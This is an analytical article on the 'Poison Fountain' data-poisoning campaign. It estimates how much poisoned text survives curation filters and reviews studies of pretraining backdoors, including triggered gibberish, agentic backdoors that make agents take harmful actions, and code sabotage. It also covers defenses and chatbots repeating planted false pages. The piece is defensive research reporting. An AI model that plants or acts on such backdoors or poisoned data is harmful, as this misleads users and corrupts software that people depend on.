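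The filters also let through other kinds of poison besides Poison Fountain's. The researchers tested three published attacks that had changed models' behavior in experiments, comparing each poisoned document with its clean original. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. A more carefully designed attack would therefore not have been easier for the filters to stop.

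### One page in FineWeb

A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training dataset, so the researchers also searched the released FineWeb dataset for the tools' output. The version they searched was built from crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but Common Crawl had stored 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in four crawls that year. Two of those crawls contained 36 of the maze pages, and the researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two.

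They found one containing Markov-generated nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl record to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from.

Finding one page matches the number expected from the reconstructed filters. They kept 3.0 percent of archived maze pages, and the crawl containing this page had stored 34 of them, so about one should have passed (34 × 0.03). This match is good evidence that the researchers' reconstruction behaves like the real FineWeb process. The page is also the only confirmed case of output from any of these tools in a released training dataset, and one page among 443 million will have no effect by itself.

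### From a terabyte served to tokens stored

Poison Fountain's forum measures its progress by how much it serves to crawlers. The amount that matters is

tokens in the dataset = tokens served × share stored × share that survives curation.

A terabyte a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would be an enormous amount if all of it reached training sets. If crawlers stored one page in a thousand, which is only a guess, they would collect 250 million tokens a day. About half of the output is text, and at FineWeb's survival rate of 13.0 percent, roughly 16 million tokens of that text would reach the dataset each day, or 6 billion a year. That would be about 0.05 percent of the data used for SmolLM3, the small model mentioned earlier.

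The year's total would be about 23 billion tokens with C4's filters and about 46 million with DCLM-baseline's. If crawlers stored one page in a million rather than one in a thousand, all these totals would be a thousand times smaller. The share of pages stored is therefore as important as the filters, and volunteers can't determine it by watching requests arrive at a server.

The only available measurement of how much of Poison Fountain's output was stored comes from Common Crawl, which archived just 14 documents. If they average 5,000 characters, which is plausible for 130 lines of code, they contain about 17,500 tokens in total. At a terabyte a day, the service would send that much in six thousandths of a second. The share stored is unknown because nobody has published how much the service actually sent between January and June. AI companies' own crawlers can collect far more than Common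 Crawl, as Silvers's experiment with a fake company showed, and they may have kept much more.

A separate study shows how quickly the losses mount up even after a page is in the archive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated adding short false comments, averaging 37.5 words, to the 3.4 percent of archived pages where it had detected comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed rules about format, 40.4 percent of those passed the English filters, and 47.1 percent of those passed a learned quality filter:

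0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

Multiplying by the two earlier shares gives 0.13 percent of all pages in the crawl. A website owner doesn't need to find a comment section, so only the later losses apply, and about 4 percent of their stored pages would survive. That is within the range the other study found for different kinds of text.

Yet the study treats 0.13 percent as a large share, and for some purposes it is. All of Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used for the Olmo 3 model, so a spammer who reached every open comment section could in principle affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. Poison Fountain's volunteers reach far fewer documents because they can add pages only to their own sites. These percentages don't show whether a given amount of poison would change a model.

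### What private filters might catch

All these survival rates come from public pipelines. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their pipelines secret, and Ifkaluva may well be right that those pipelines are better. For example, a company that trains a small trial model on each batch of data could notice that a batch made the model worse at programming without knowing which pages caused the problem. But this would work only if the batch contained enough poison to measurably affect the model.

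Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the comment study, rewriting removed the gibberish and repeated instructions that some attacks rely on, but about two-thirds of the false claims that favored one company over another survived. Poison Fountain's data contains both scrambled phrases and false details, such as wrong numbers and invented software versions. A rewriter would probably repair the phrases but could easily keep the false details.

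The service may also have changed since the researchers collected their sample in August 2026. Its developer updates it often and can see from the published results which rule removes most of the text. Developers of training sets can read the same results, and could block the disclosed addresses or add checks on whether code works.

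## What poisoned documents do to a model

Poison Fountain's founders and the Monash researchers both drew on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 documents were enough to poison a language model. The result is strong, but it concerns a hidden reaction to one phrase, while Poison Fountain wants to make models worse in general.

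### 72 models and one trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each combination, scattered at random, and trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

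Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally. The team chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a chatbot obey dangerous requests would only show up after safety training had taught the chatbot to refuse them.

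They measured success with perplexity, a gauge of how unusual a text looks. Each model continued 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and the team compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text became noticeably worse at about that point. For example, if a model's normal output had a perplexity of 30, an increase of 50 would raise the average penalty per token from 3.4 (log 30) to 4.4 (log 80).

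The threshold for a successful attack is a judgment call, but the results weren't close to it. By the end of training, 250 or 500 poisoned documents had raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's data, that is

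420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

When the smallest model was trained on the usual amount of text, poisoned documents made up 0.0035 percent of it. Their share was less than one-twentieth of that for the largest model, but they worked about as well.

### Why the count mattered more than the share

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. Poisoning a fixed percentage gets harder as models grow, because it takes more documents, but an attack that needs only 250 documents gets easier, because a bigger dataset has more places to hide them.

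The most likely reason dilution didn't help is that the clean text never contained the trigger. In pretraining, a model gets the lowest penalty when its predictions match how often each continuation follows a given piece of text. If the trigger appears 250 times and gibberish follows every time, another 100 billion tokens of clean text leave that frequency at 100 percent. Clean text can still weaken the link between the trigger and gibberish, because training on it keeps adjusting the same parameters. But larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may make up for the dilution.

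They checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, with between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behavior.

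Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. For Llama 3.1, a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the total number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks toward zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61 percent in a dataset of 1,000 examples and 49 percent in one of 100,000. So a hundred times as much data costs the attacker surprisingly little. Other formulas might fit the results equally well, as the researchers acknowledge.

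### What later training does to a backdoor

The German backdoor slowly weakened when the team trained Pythia for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text only. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they tried too few mixtures to find a pattern.

Training against the unwanted behavior worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the team showed poisoned models examples of German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably but didn't remove it. The test made removal easier, though, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could choose examples to counter it. A company that doesn't know it has been attacked can't do that. Souly and colleagues also say they did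 not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent take a harmful action when it encountered a trigger. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. The last stage rewarded the model for completing tasks that a computer could check.

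With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last, so post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the other trigger, the rate fell slightly, from 13.1 to 10.5 percent. Smaller models were less vulnerable, at 51.9 and 13.1 percent with the more effective trigger.

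The two studies' results can be reconciled because the training used against the German backdoor practiced the opposite behavior, while the clean post-training in the later study never covered the behavior that the trigger set off. The later study also used far more poison in its main runs, about 100 million tokens. But when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document study, the largest model still sometimes took the harmful action.

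### What the poison left unharmed

An effective backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance intact, because a decline would make its developer suspicious. Souly and colleagues tested this with a Pythia model whose training included five fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each. The total of 5,120 poisoned examples was about 20 times as many as in the famous result. They compared the model with a clean copy on eight standard benchmarks of language and reasoning. The largest difference was one percentage point, and the poisoned model did slightly better on four of the eight.

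In the study by Hu and colleagues, 100 million poisoned tokens also did not lower general ability. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on benchmarks after poisoned pretraining and 58.3 percent after clean pretraining.

These results are evidence against the claim that a few hundred documents can spoil a model. The Monash article's claim about models of any size is true, at most, of outputs that follow the trigger. "Any size" is also an overstatement, since the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and the largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion.

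Researchers sometimes blur the same distinction. *Anti-AI in the Wild* argues that poisoning services may affect models that train on their output, because a small number of poisoned documents can change a model's behavior. That may be true, but the experiments with triggers are weak evidence for it, because Poison Fountain's documents share no trigger and rarely repeat the same errors.

### Correct examples against wrong ones

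A false statement about the real world usually has competition. Suppose that 250 pages give Earth's radius as 7,381 km, like the flawed satellite function, and 100,000 pages give the correct 6,371 km. A model that matched those frequencies would give the wrong figure a probability of 250 / 100,250, or about 0.25 percent. The same calculation gives very different answers for other targets:

| What the 250 documents teach | Correct examples in the data | Probability of the poisoned continuation |
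| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger found nowhere else | 0 | 100% |
| A wrong figure for something obscure | 250 | 50% |
| A wrong figure for something well known | 100,000 | 0.25% |

The numbers of correct examples are invented, and real models don't simply count. They also use everything else on the page, and they can favor one answer over another that is just as common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for such a preference by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test measured

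share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(every possible wrong answer)),

so a model that merely copied the frequencies would score 50 percent.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solutions 59 percent of the time, while models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for them. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, no model in the main experiment favored the correct ones, choosing them only 43.5 to 48.8 percent of the time. A consistent false rule can be as easy to learn as the correct one because, unlike random errors, it gives the model a pattern to learn.

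This counts against Poison Fountain, whose errors are varied. A campaign that repeated one false rule everywhere would probably teach that rule more effectively, but the campaign would be easier to detect and would damage the model in only one subject. However, the evidence comes from tiny models and school-style mathematics, and even the 86-million-parameter model favored the truth only modestly.

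### How damage grows with the share of poison

Another study measured general degradation directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poison and tested them on clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share of the tokens, the damage is

Δ(*ε*) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1.

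A Δ of 0.1 means perplexity on clean text is 10 percent higher. The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where the exponent *a* determines how fast the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer.

A simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean text moves a model's parameters toward the point where the penalty on that text is lowest. If a small share *ε* of the training text is poisoned, the parameters end up a distance of about *kε* from that point, where *k* is a constant. Near that point, the penalty on clean text rises with the square of the distance, so it increases by about ½*h*(*kε*)², where *h* measures how sharply the penalty curves. Cutting the poison's share tenfold would then cut the damage about a hundredfold.

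The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. To explain this, Halder and colleagues developed a simplified mathematical model in which much of the useful information is in rare examples. Clean examples of something dilute the poison when they are plentiful, but a single poisoned example can outweigh them when there are only a few. In one version of the mathematical model, the exponent is 1 when clean examples are plentiful and 0.5 when there are few.

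The effect of a small campaign depends heavily on the exponent. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that 10 percent poison raises perplexity by 10 percent. It applies the power law to 0.05 percent, the share Poison Fountain might reach in a year under the previous section's optimistic assumptions, and to 0.00016 percent, the share in the 250-document study.

| Share of poison | Damage if *a* = 0.5 | Damage if *a* = 1 | Damage if *a* = 2 |
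| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.05% | 0.00025% |
| 0.00016% | 0.04% | 0.00016% | Practically none |

Even in the column most favorable to the campaign, a few hundred documents have little effect. But it is unclear whether the power law holds for such small shares. Halder and colleagues deliberately used more poison than backdoor studies do, and they say the effect of very small shares needs more experiments. Their poison also differed from Poison Fountain's. It was gibberish or French text after a fixed trigger, so the damage to ordinary text was a side effect.

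Flawed but readable text may do less harm than gibberish. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) found that models improved as the share of high-quality data rose, but suggested that they can still learn things like grammar and context from partly corrupted examples. By the same reasoning, a model can still learn how to write a Python function from one that has a single wrong constant.

### Errors about a single subject

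A few hundred documents might do more harm if they all made the same false claims about one obscure subject, because the training data would contain few correct examples about it, as in the middle row of the frequency table. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. Poison Fountain spreads its errors over many programming languages and topics, so the same number of documents would put far fewer errors into any one of them.

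A model could be harmed in this way even if its benchmark scores didn't change. The benchmarks in the backdoor studies might not have detected a few newly learned falsehoods about unusual subjects. They would be much more likely to detect a broad decline in ability, which is what Poison Fountain's founders hope for.

### What flawed code teaches

Code matters most to the campaign, and models learn flaws from the code they are trained on. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 12 recurring links between flaws in training data and flaws in the code that models write. According to the review, other causes include the model's design and the wording of a request, and researchers still need controlled experiments to separate the causes.

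One of the larger experiments used flaws already in public code. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 4.4 million Python functions. An automatic checker found problems such as security weaknesses in 4.98 percent of them. When the model then wrote about 551,000 functions, 5.85 percent had such problems. The team removed the flawed functions, along with others that contained syntax errors, and trained a second model on the rest, which produced such problems in 2.16 percent of the functions it wrote.

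It had therefore taken about 220,000 flawed functions, rather than hundreds, to raise the rate of flawed output by 3.7 percentage points. The two models were about equally good at writing functions that did what they were supposed to do. The checker looked for known patterns, which many programmers repeat, so these flaws were probably easier to learn than Poison Fountain's one-off errors.

FunPoison, a tool that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Train in Vain*, comes closer to general sabotage. It is meant for people who publish code but don't want AI companies to train on it. FunPoison inserts short fragments that run but don't affect what the program does, so the code stays useful to other programmers. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100,000 Java functions and tested it on 164 programming tasks:

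| Fine-tuning data | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| 10% of functions altered by FunPoison | 20% |
| 10% altered, with the fragments placed where they never run | 38% |

When 10,000 of the 100,000 functions were altered, the model did worse than it did without fine-tuning. The last row suggests that the fragments do harm only when they are part of the code that runs, because the model then learns to put similar clutter into its own programs. Poisoning also hurt larger models. A 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama solved 31 percent of the tasks after clean training and 23 percent after poisoned training.

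FunPoison shows that sabotage without a trigger can work, but the result may not apply to Poison Fountain. FunPoison's code is correct, whereas Poison Fountain's is often wrong, and wrong code did much less damage in the same study. Xiao and colleagues also tested an older method, CoProtector, which breaks the code, splices in pieces of other programs or gives variables confusing names. These changes had a noticeable effect only when every function in the dataset contained them. At lower shares, the models still improved with training. Reversing the meaning of comments had no significant effect at any share.

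The comparison isn't exact, because CoProtector's damage is cruder than Poison Fountain's errors, such as a swapped branch or a wrong constant. Those subtler errors might be harder for a model to ignore, but they also leave more of the program intact for it to learn from.

The experiment also used fine-tuning, where 100,000 functions were the last thing the model learned. Ten percent of SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens would be 1.12 trillion, nearly 200 times the 6 billion that Poison Fountain might get into a dataset in a year under the optimistic assumptions above. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in large-scale pretraining.

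### How rewards for working code could correct errors

Many developers now have a model practice programming after pretraining. The model writes several programs for the same task, a computer runs them against tests, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. An error from pretraining that makes programs fail should therefore become rarer.

Suppose that a model writes eight programs and six pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.75. In one common method, which Hu and colleagues used in their last stage, what counts is how far each attempt is above or below the average:

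passing attempt: 1 − 0.75 = +0.25
failing attempt: 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

The software also scales these numbers by how much the scores vary, then makes the model more likely to produce the successful programs and less likely to produce the failed ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task because the scores don't differ. The method works best on errors that a model makes some of the time, and a mixture of right and wrong training examples should produce errors of this kind.

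The tests must be good enough to detect the error. A test that accepted any sensible angle would pass the satellite function with the wrong radius, and training might then reinforce the mistake. Errors in rarely used software are also more likely to survive, because the practice tasks may never involve it.

Much of Poison Fountain's output isn't code. This kind of training would do little about false statements in text, because a computer can't check whether a baseball team in a news story exists by running the story. Developers can also reward correct answers to factual questions, but this only helps if they ask about the facts that the poisoned documents get wrong.

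Backdoors can survive for a similar reason. If the trigger never appears in the practice tasks, the model never shows the bad behavior there, so the software has nothing to penalize. The campaign's errors would appear in ordinary programs, where tests can catch them, so general sabotage of code is probably easier to undo than a backdoor. That is still a prediction, and Xiao and colleagues list training with rewards among the conditions in which FunPoison's effect is unknown.

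### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test of a model trained on Poison Fountain's output. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the most detailed study of the service, checked the material for errors and ran it through filters but did not train a model on it. No experiment therefore supports either the claims on the campaign's forum that the poison works or confident claims that it can't.

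There is also a gap in the research on large models. The 2026 pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, Halder and colleagues, and Krestnikov used models of at most about 4 billion parameters, smaller than the 13-billion-parameter models of 2025. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors became more effective as models grew. The trend for general degradation is harder to read. Halder and colleagues found that both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A larger *C* means more damage at any given share, but a larger *a* means the damage falls faster as the share shrinks, and a small campaign can supply only a small share.

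Researchers could usefully test Poison Fountain's effect without a giant model. They could collect its code and text, mix them into pretraining data at several shares between 0.01 and 10 percent, and compare the results with models that received the same amount of ordinary material. They would need to test the models on programming tasks and on facts about obscure subjects, both before and after training with rewards. If a 0.05 percent share made a measurable difference that remained after training with rewards, the campaign's goal of a terabyte a day would look much less far-fetched.

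## Defenses against poisoning, and its harm to others

The filters in public pipelines mostly check how a page looks, so a developer who wants to keep out well-written falsehoods needs other defenses. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, covers defenses for each stage of training. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, favor examples that seem reliable during training, and look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. The methods used during and after training require access to the model's internal numbers, and those for finished models also need a small set of examples known to be clean. A company that trains its own model can use all of these defenses, but a hospital that rents access to a chatbot can use very few.

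### Blocking bad sources and choosing good ones

The simplest defense is to skip the sites that serve poison, as daft_pink suggested in the January thread *Poison Fountain*. Activists make this easier when they announce their sites on Reddit. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers use these announcements as a warning, since they identify a site no matter how convincing its material is. But the Reddit posts led the researchers to only 11.5 percent of the distinct tool-generated documents they found in Common Crawl. The other 88.5 percent came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post had disclosed. Missing those sites does little harm because Iocaine's output rarely survives curation, but a blocklist based on Reddit posts would also miss a volunteer who quietly relays Poison Fountain.

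*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes, but doesn't test, some checks that don't depend on anyone's announcement. A developer could strip out comments or filter them separately from the article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare two snapshots of a page and distrust text that appeared in between. These checks would hinder a spammer who posts on other people's sites more than a Poison Fountain volunteer, who owns the site and can make the flawed pages look like part of it.

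Developers can also start from sources they trust, which is fairly practical in medicine. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile, a well-known training dataset, come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts. A developer could keep those, drop the open web, and still have most of the medical material.

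Licensing is a less reassuring defense. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts, but according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects a bot. The same article estimates that 40 cents of purchased upvotes can lift a planted post to the level that chatbots quote. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the forum is clearly satire. A company that licensed everything on Reddit would have to remove the forum's posts itself.

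### Checking code and facts

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also recommends checking the content, starting with whether the software packages a program imports, or loads, exist. This check is easy to automate but fails on its own, because Poison Fountain's code refers to missing packages less often than genuine code does, so the check would remove a larger share of the good code than of the bad. Checking the names a program uses from Python's standard library, the packages that come with the language, hardly helps either. Among documents that used the library, 3.4 percent of Poison Fountain's named something that doesn't exist in it, compared with 3.8 percent in The Stack.

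Running the code is a stronger test and would catch the broken satellite function. But a developer needs an isolated machine, the right versions of other packages and sensible inputs, and many files in a training set are pieces of larger projects that can't run alone. Running the code would also miss subtler errors, such as the swapped branches, unless a test checked for the right answer. This defense is therefore more practical for a selected collection of code than for a whole crawl.

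Comparing facts across sources should work fairly well against Poison Fountain, because its errors rarely repeat. The nonexistent Fort Worth Astros, for example, would not appear on any accurate sports page. But many true details, such as the score of a school game, also appear on only one page, so a strict rule requiring a second source would remove those too.

Counting the pages that make a claim doesn't protect against coordinated lies. *When the Internet Lies to AI*, a blog post, points out that ten pages repeating the same lie are not ten independent sources. A program that counted matching pages would rate a lie as more credible each time a propaganda network copied it. To avoid this, a developer has to work out where each claim started, and still has to judge whether that source is reliable.

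### Testing the finished model

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting poisoning. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 percent. Yet the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

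Alber and colleagues then checked what the models wrote against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. They also report an F1 score of 85.7 percent, which combines the share of harmful content caught (*R*) with the share of alarms that were correct (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

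With *R* at 0.919, *P* is about 0.80, so roughly one alarm in five was false. NYU Langone, the health system where the team's leader works, reports that the check runs almost in real time on ordinary consumer hardware. The check protects users without repairing the model, but it depends on a reliable database of the subject, and no such database could list every correct way to write a program.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a method for repairing poisoned models that summarize text. It looks for training examples with an unusually strong influence on the model's behavior and then trains their effect out, because a poisoned example has to be influential to work. Each of Poison Fountain's scattered errors probably has very little influence, so this method would tend to miss them, though an error that weak should also do little damage by itself.

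Normal post-training can weaken some poison by accident. In the comment study, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that included short planted claims favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted claims making up 0.001 percent of the tokens raised the preference score from 52.5 to 63.7 percent, where 50 percent meant no preference. After tuning on clean examples, the poisoned model scored only 2.3 points above a clean one.

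That result is more encouraging than the one for triggered backdoors, which survived clean post-training in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. But it also shows that a small proportion of consistent propaganda can shift a model before tuning. That proportion can still be a lot of text, since 0.001 percent of SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion tokens would be 112 million tokens, or about two million comments of the length used in the study.

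### What AI companies have said

When Anthropic announced the 250-document study in October 2025, it acknowledged concerns about publishing the findings but judged that the benefits outweighed them. According to Red Hot Cyber, the company did not want defenders to be caught off guard by attacks they had thought impossible, and it named data filtering, backdoor detection and post-training as ways to reduce the risk. Malwarebytes quotes Anthropic as saying it was unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that attackers control a fixed percentage of a model's training data.

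The concern about publishing was reasonable. Within about three months, Poison Fountain was citing the study to help argue for sabotage. But unlike the attack in the study, Poison Fountain's doesn't use a trigger, so publication may have encouraged activists more than it improved their methods.

Developers of open models have also published research on poisoning. Noah Smith, one of the comment study's five authors, also works at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds Olmo 3. The team simulated its attack on the filters used for Olmo 3's training data.

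Public statements by AI companies about Poison Fountain are hard to find. The companies have a good reason to keep quiet, since describing a filter would help the service's developer get around it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, left open whether companies could easily filter out the material.

Companies have said more about errors the public could see. After its search tool displayed a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, DuckDuckGo said someone had deliberately tricked the tool, corrected the answer and planned updates, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The answer had cited a made-up news article and an unrelated ABC News report. Reddit told AdNews that its improved systems were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments.

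### Free training material for filters

In the January thread, posion_set_321 imagined AI companies thanking the campaign for its "free work", because they could download the poison and use it to improve their cleaning programs. randomcatuser also thought that publishing the service would push researchers to invent better filters.

This is a good argument, since anyone can request samples from the service. But most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, so a detector carelessly trained on the samples might learn to reject documentation, as one existing rule already tends to do. Since the service probably starts from real documents, a company could try to find the originals and train a detector on the differences, so that it learns to recognize the errors rather than the format.

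One counterargument is that these defenses still cost money. Even mapontosevenths, who thought the poison was trivial to filter, conceded that opponents might make AI more expensive, and orwin expected the cost of curation to rise. Companies could also have to update their detectors repeatedly because the service often releases new versions.

I think both sides are right, but the cost argument is weak when applied to the biggest companies. They can build one detector and run it on all their data, and they already employ people for this sort of work. Smaller developers would feel the expense more. Costs would become serious for everyone only if no cheap detector worked and companies had to check facts and run code on a huge scale.

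### The hot dog page

The easiest way to make a chatbot repeat a false claim is to publish it on a web page the chatbot can look up, which requires no tampering with its training. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added "this is not satire" to the page, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

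Schneier's title is misleading, because nobody trains and releases a new model in a day. The chatbots must have found the page through retrieval, which differs from training in several ways:

| | Retrieval | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a false page can take effect | Within hours or days | When a new model comes out |
| What it competes with | The few pages a search returns | Everything in the dataset on that subject |
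| What stands in its way | The search engine's choice of pages | Crawling, curation and later training |
| How a company can undo it | Block the page | Train against the error, or retrain without the page |

Germain also picked an unusually easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that practically nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so his page had little competition. A later experiment also suggests that results depend on the topic. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' other topics didn't catch on.

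False claims that a chatbot picks up through retrieval can disappear just as quickly. By February 25, a reader of Schneier's blog had asked the chatbot Grok the same question, and it answered that Germain had published a deliberately fake article, presumably because it had retrieved news coverage of the prank. Germain's admission would not have removed the claim from a model that had already learned it in training.

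Companies have noticed how well this works. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, compounds popular with people who experiment on their own bodies, spammed a biohacking forum on Reddit to influence chatbots. Reddit is a natural target because it is one of the sources chatbots cite most, according to *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Robbie Ford, a media lecturer at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

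### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Propagandists can use the open web in the same way as protesters, and the Pravda network has been much better at getting its pages into Common Crawl. The network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that the archive held roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. By comparison, Common Crawl's six crawls in the first half of 2026 held 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own server.

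Part of the difference is technical. The Pravda site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages, so they can easily find and copy everything. Glassbridge, a network linked to Chinese state media, accidentally made its pages hard to copy. Their text loads only in a visitor's browser, so Common Crawl mostly saved the pages without it.

The audit couldn't show what the Pravda pages do to a model because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. Researchers instead gave the model the first sentence of older propaganda articles and checked whether it could continue them. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything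 from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Reciting an article from its opening line is also different from repeating its claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. DFRLab goes beyond its evidence when it predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 is a tiny share. The prediction is most plausible for subjects that hardly anyone else writes about, and for languages with less text online.

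DFRLab also considers full retraining the only cure once a model has learned the material, though the comment study suggests that tuning on clean data can at least weaken its effect. DFRLab mainly recommends auditing archives and removing such content before training. This is sensible, but it is easier to do for Pravda than for Poison Fountain, because researchers already track Pravda's sites, while a protester's relay may be part of an ordinary blog full of honest articles.

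### Who would be hurt

If Poison Fountain worked as intended, it would probably first harm people who use AI to write software, and then anyone who depends on that software. AI companies would lose some business, but a user with a wrong constant in a heat calculation might not find out until something failed. In the January thread, akkad33 asked what would happen if someone followed a model's medical advice and died. nxpnsv replied that relying on such advice was already unsafe, which may be true, but poisoning would increase the risk.

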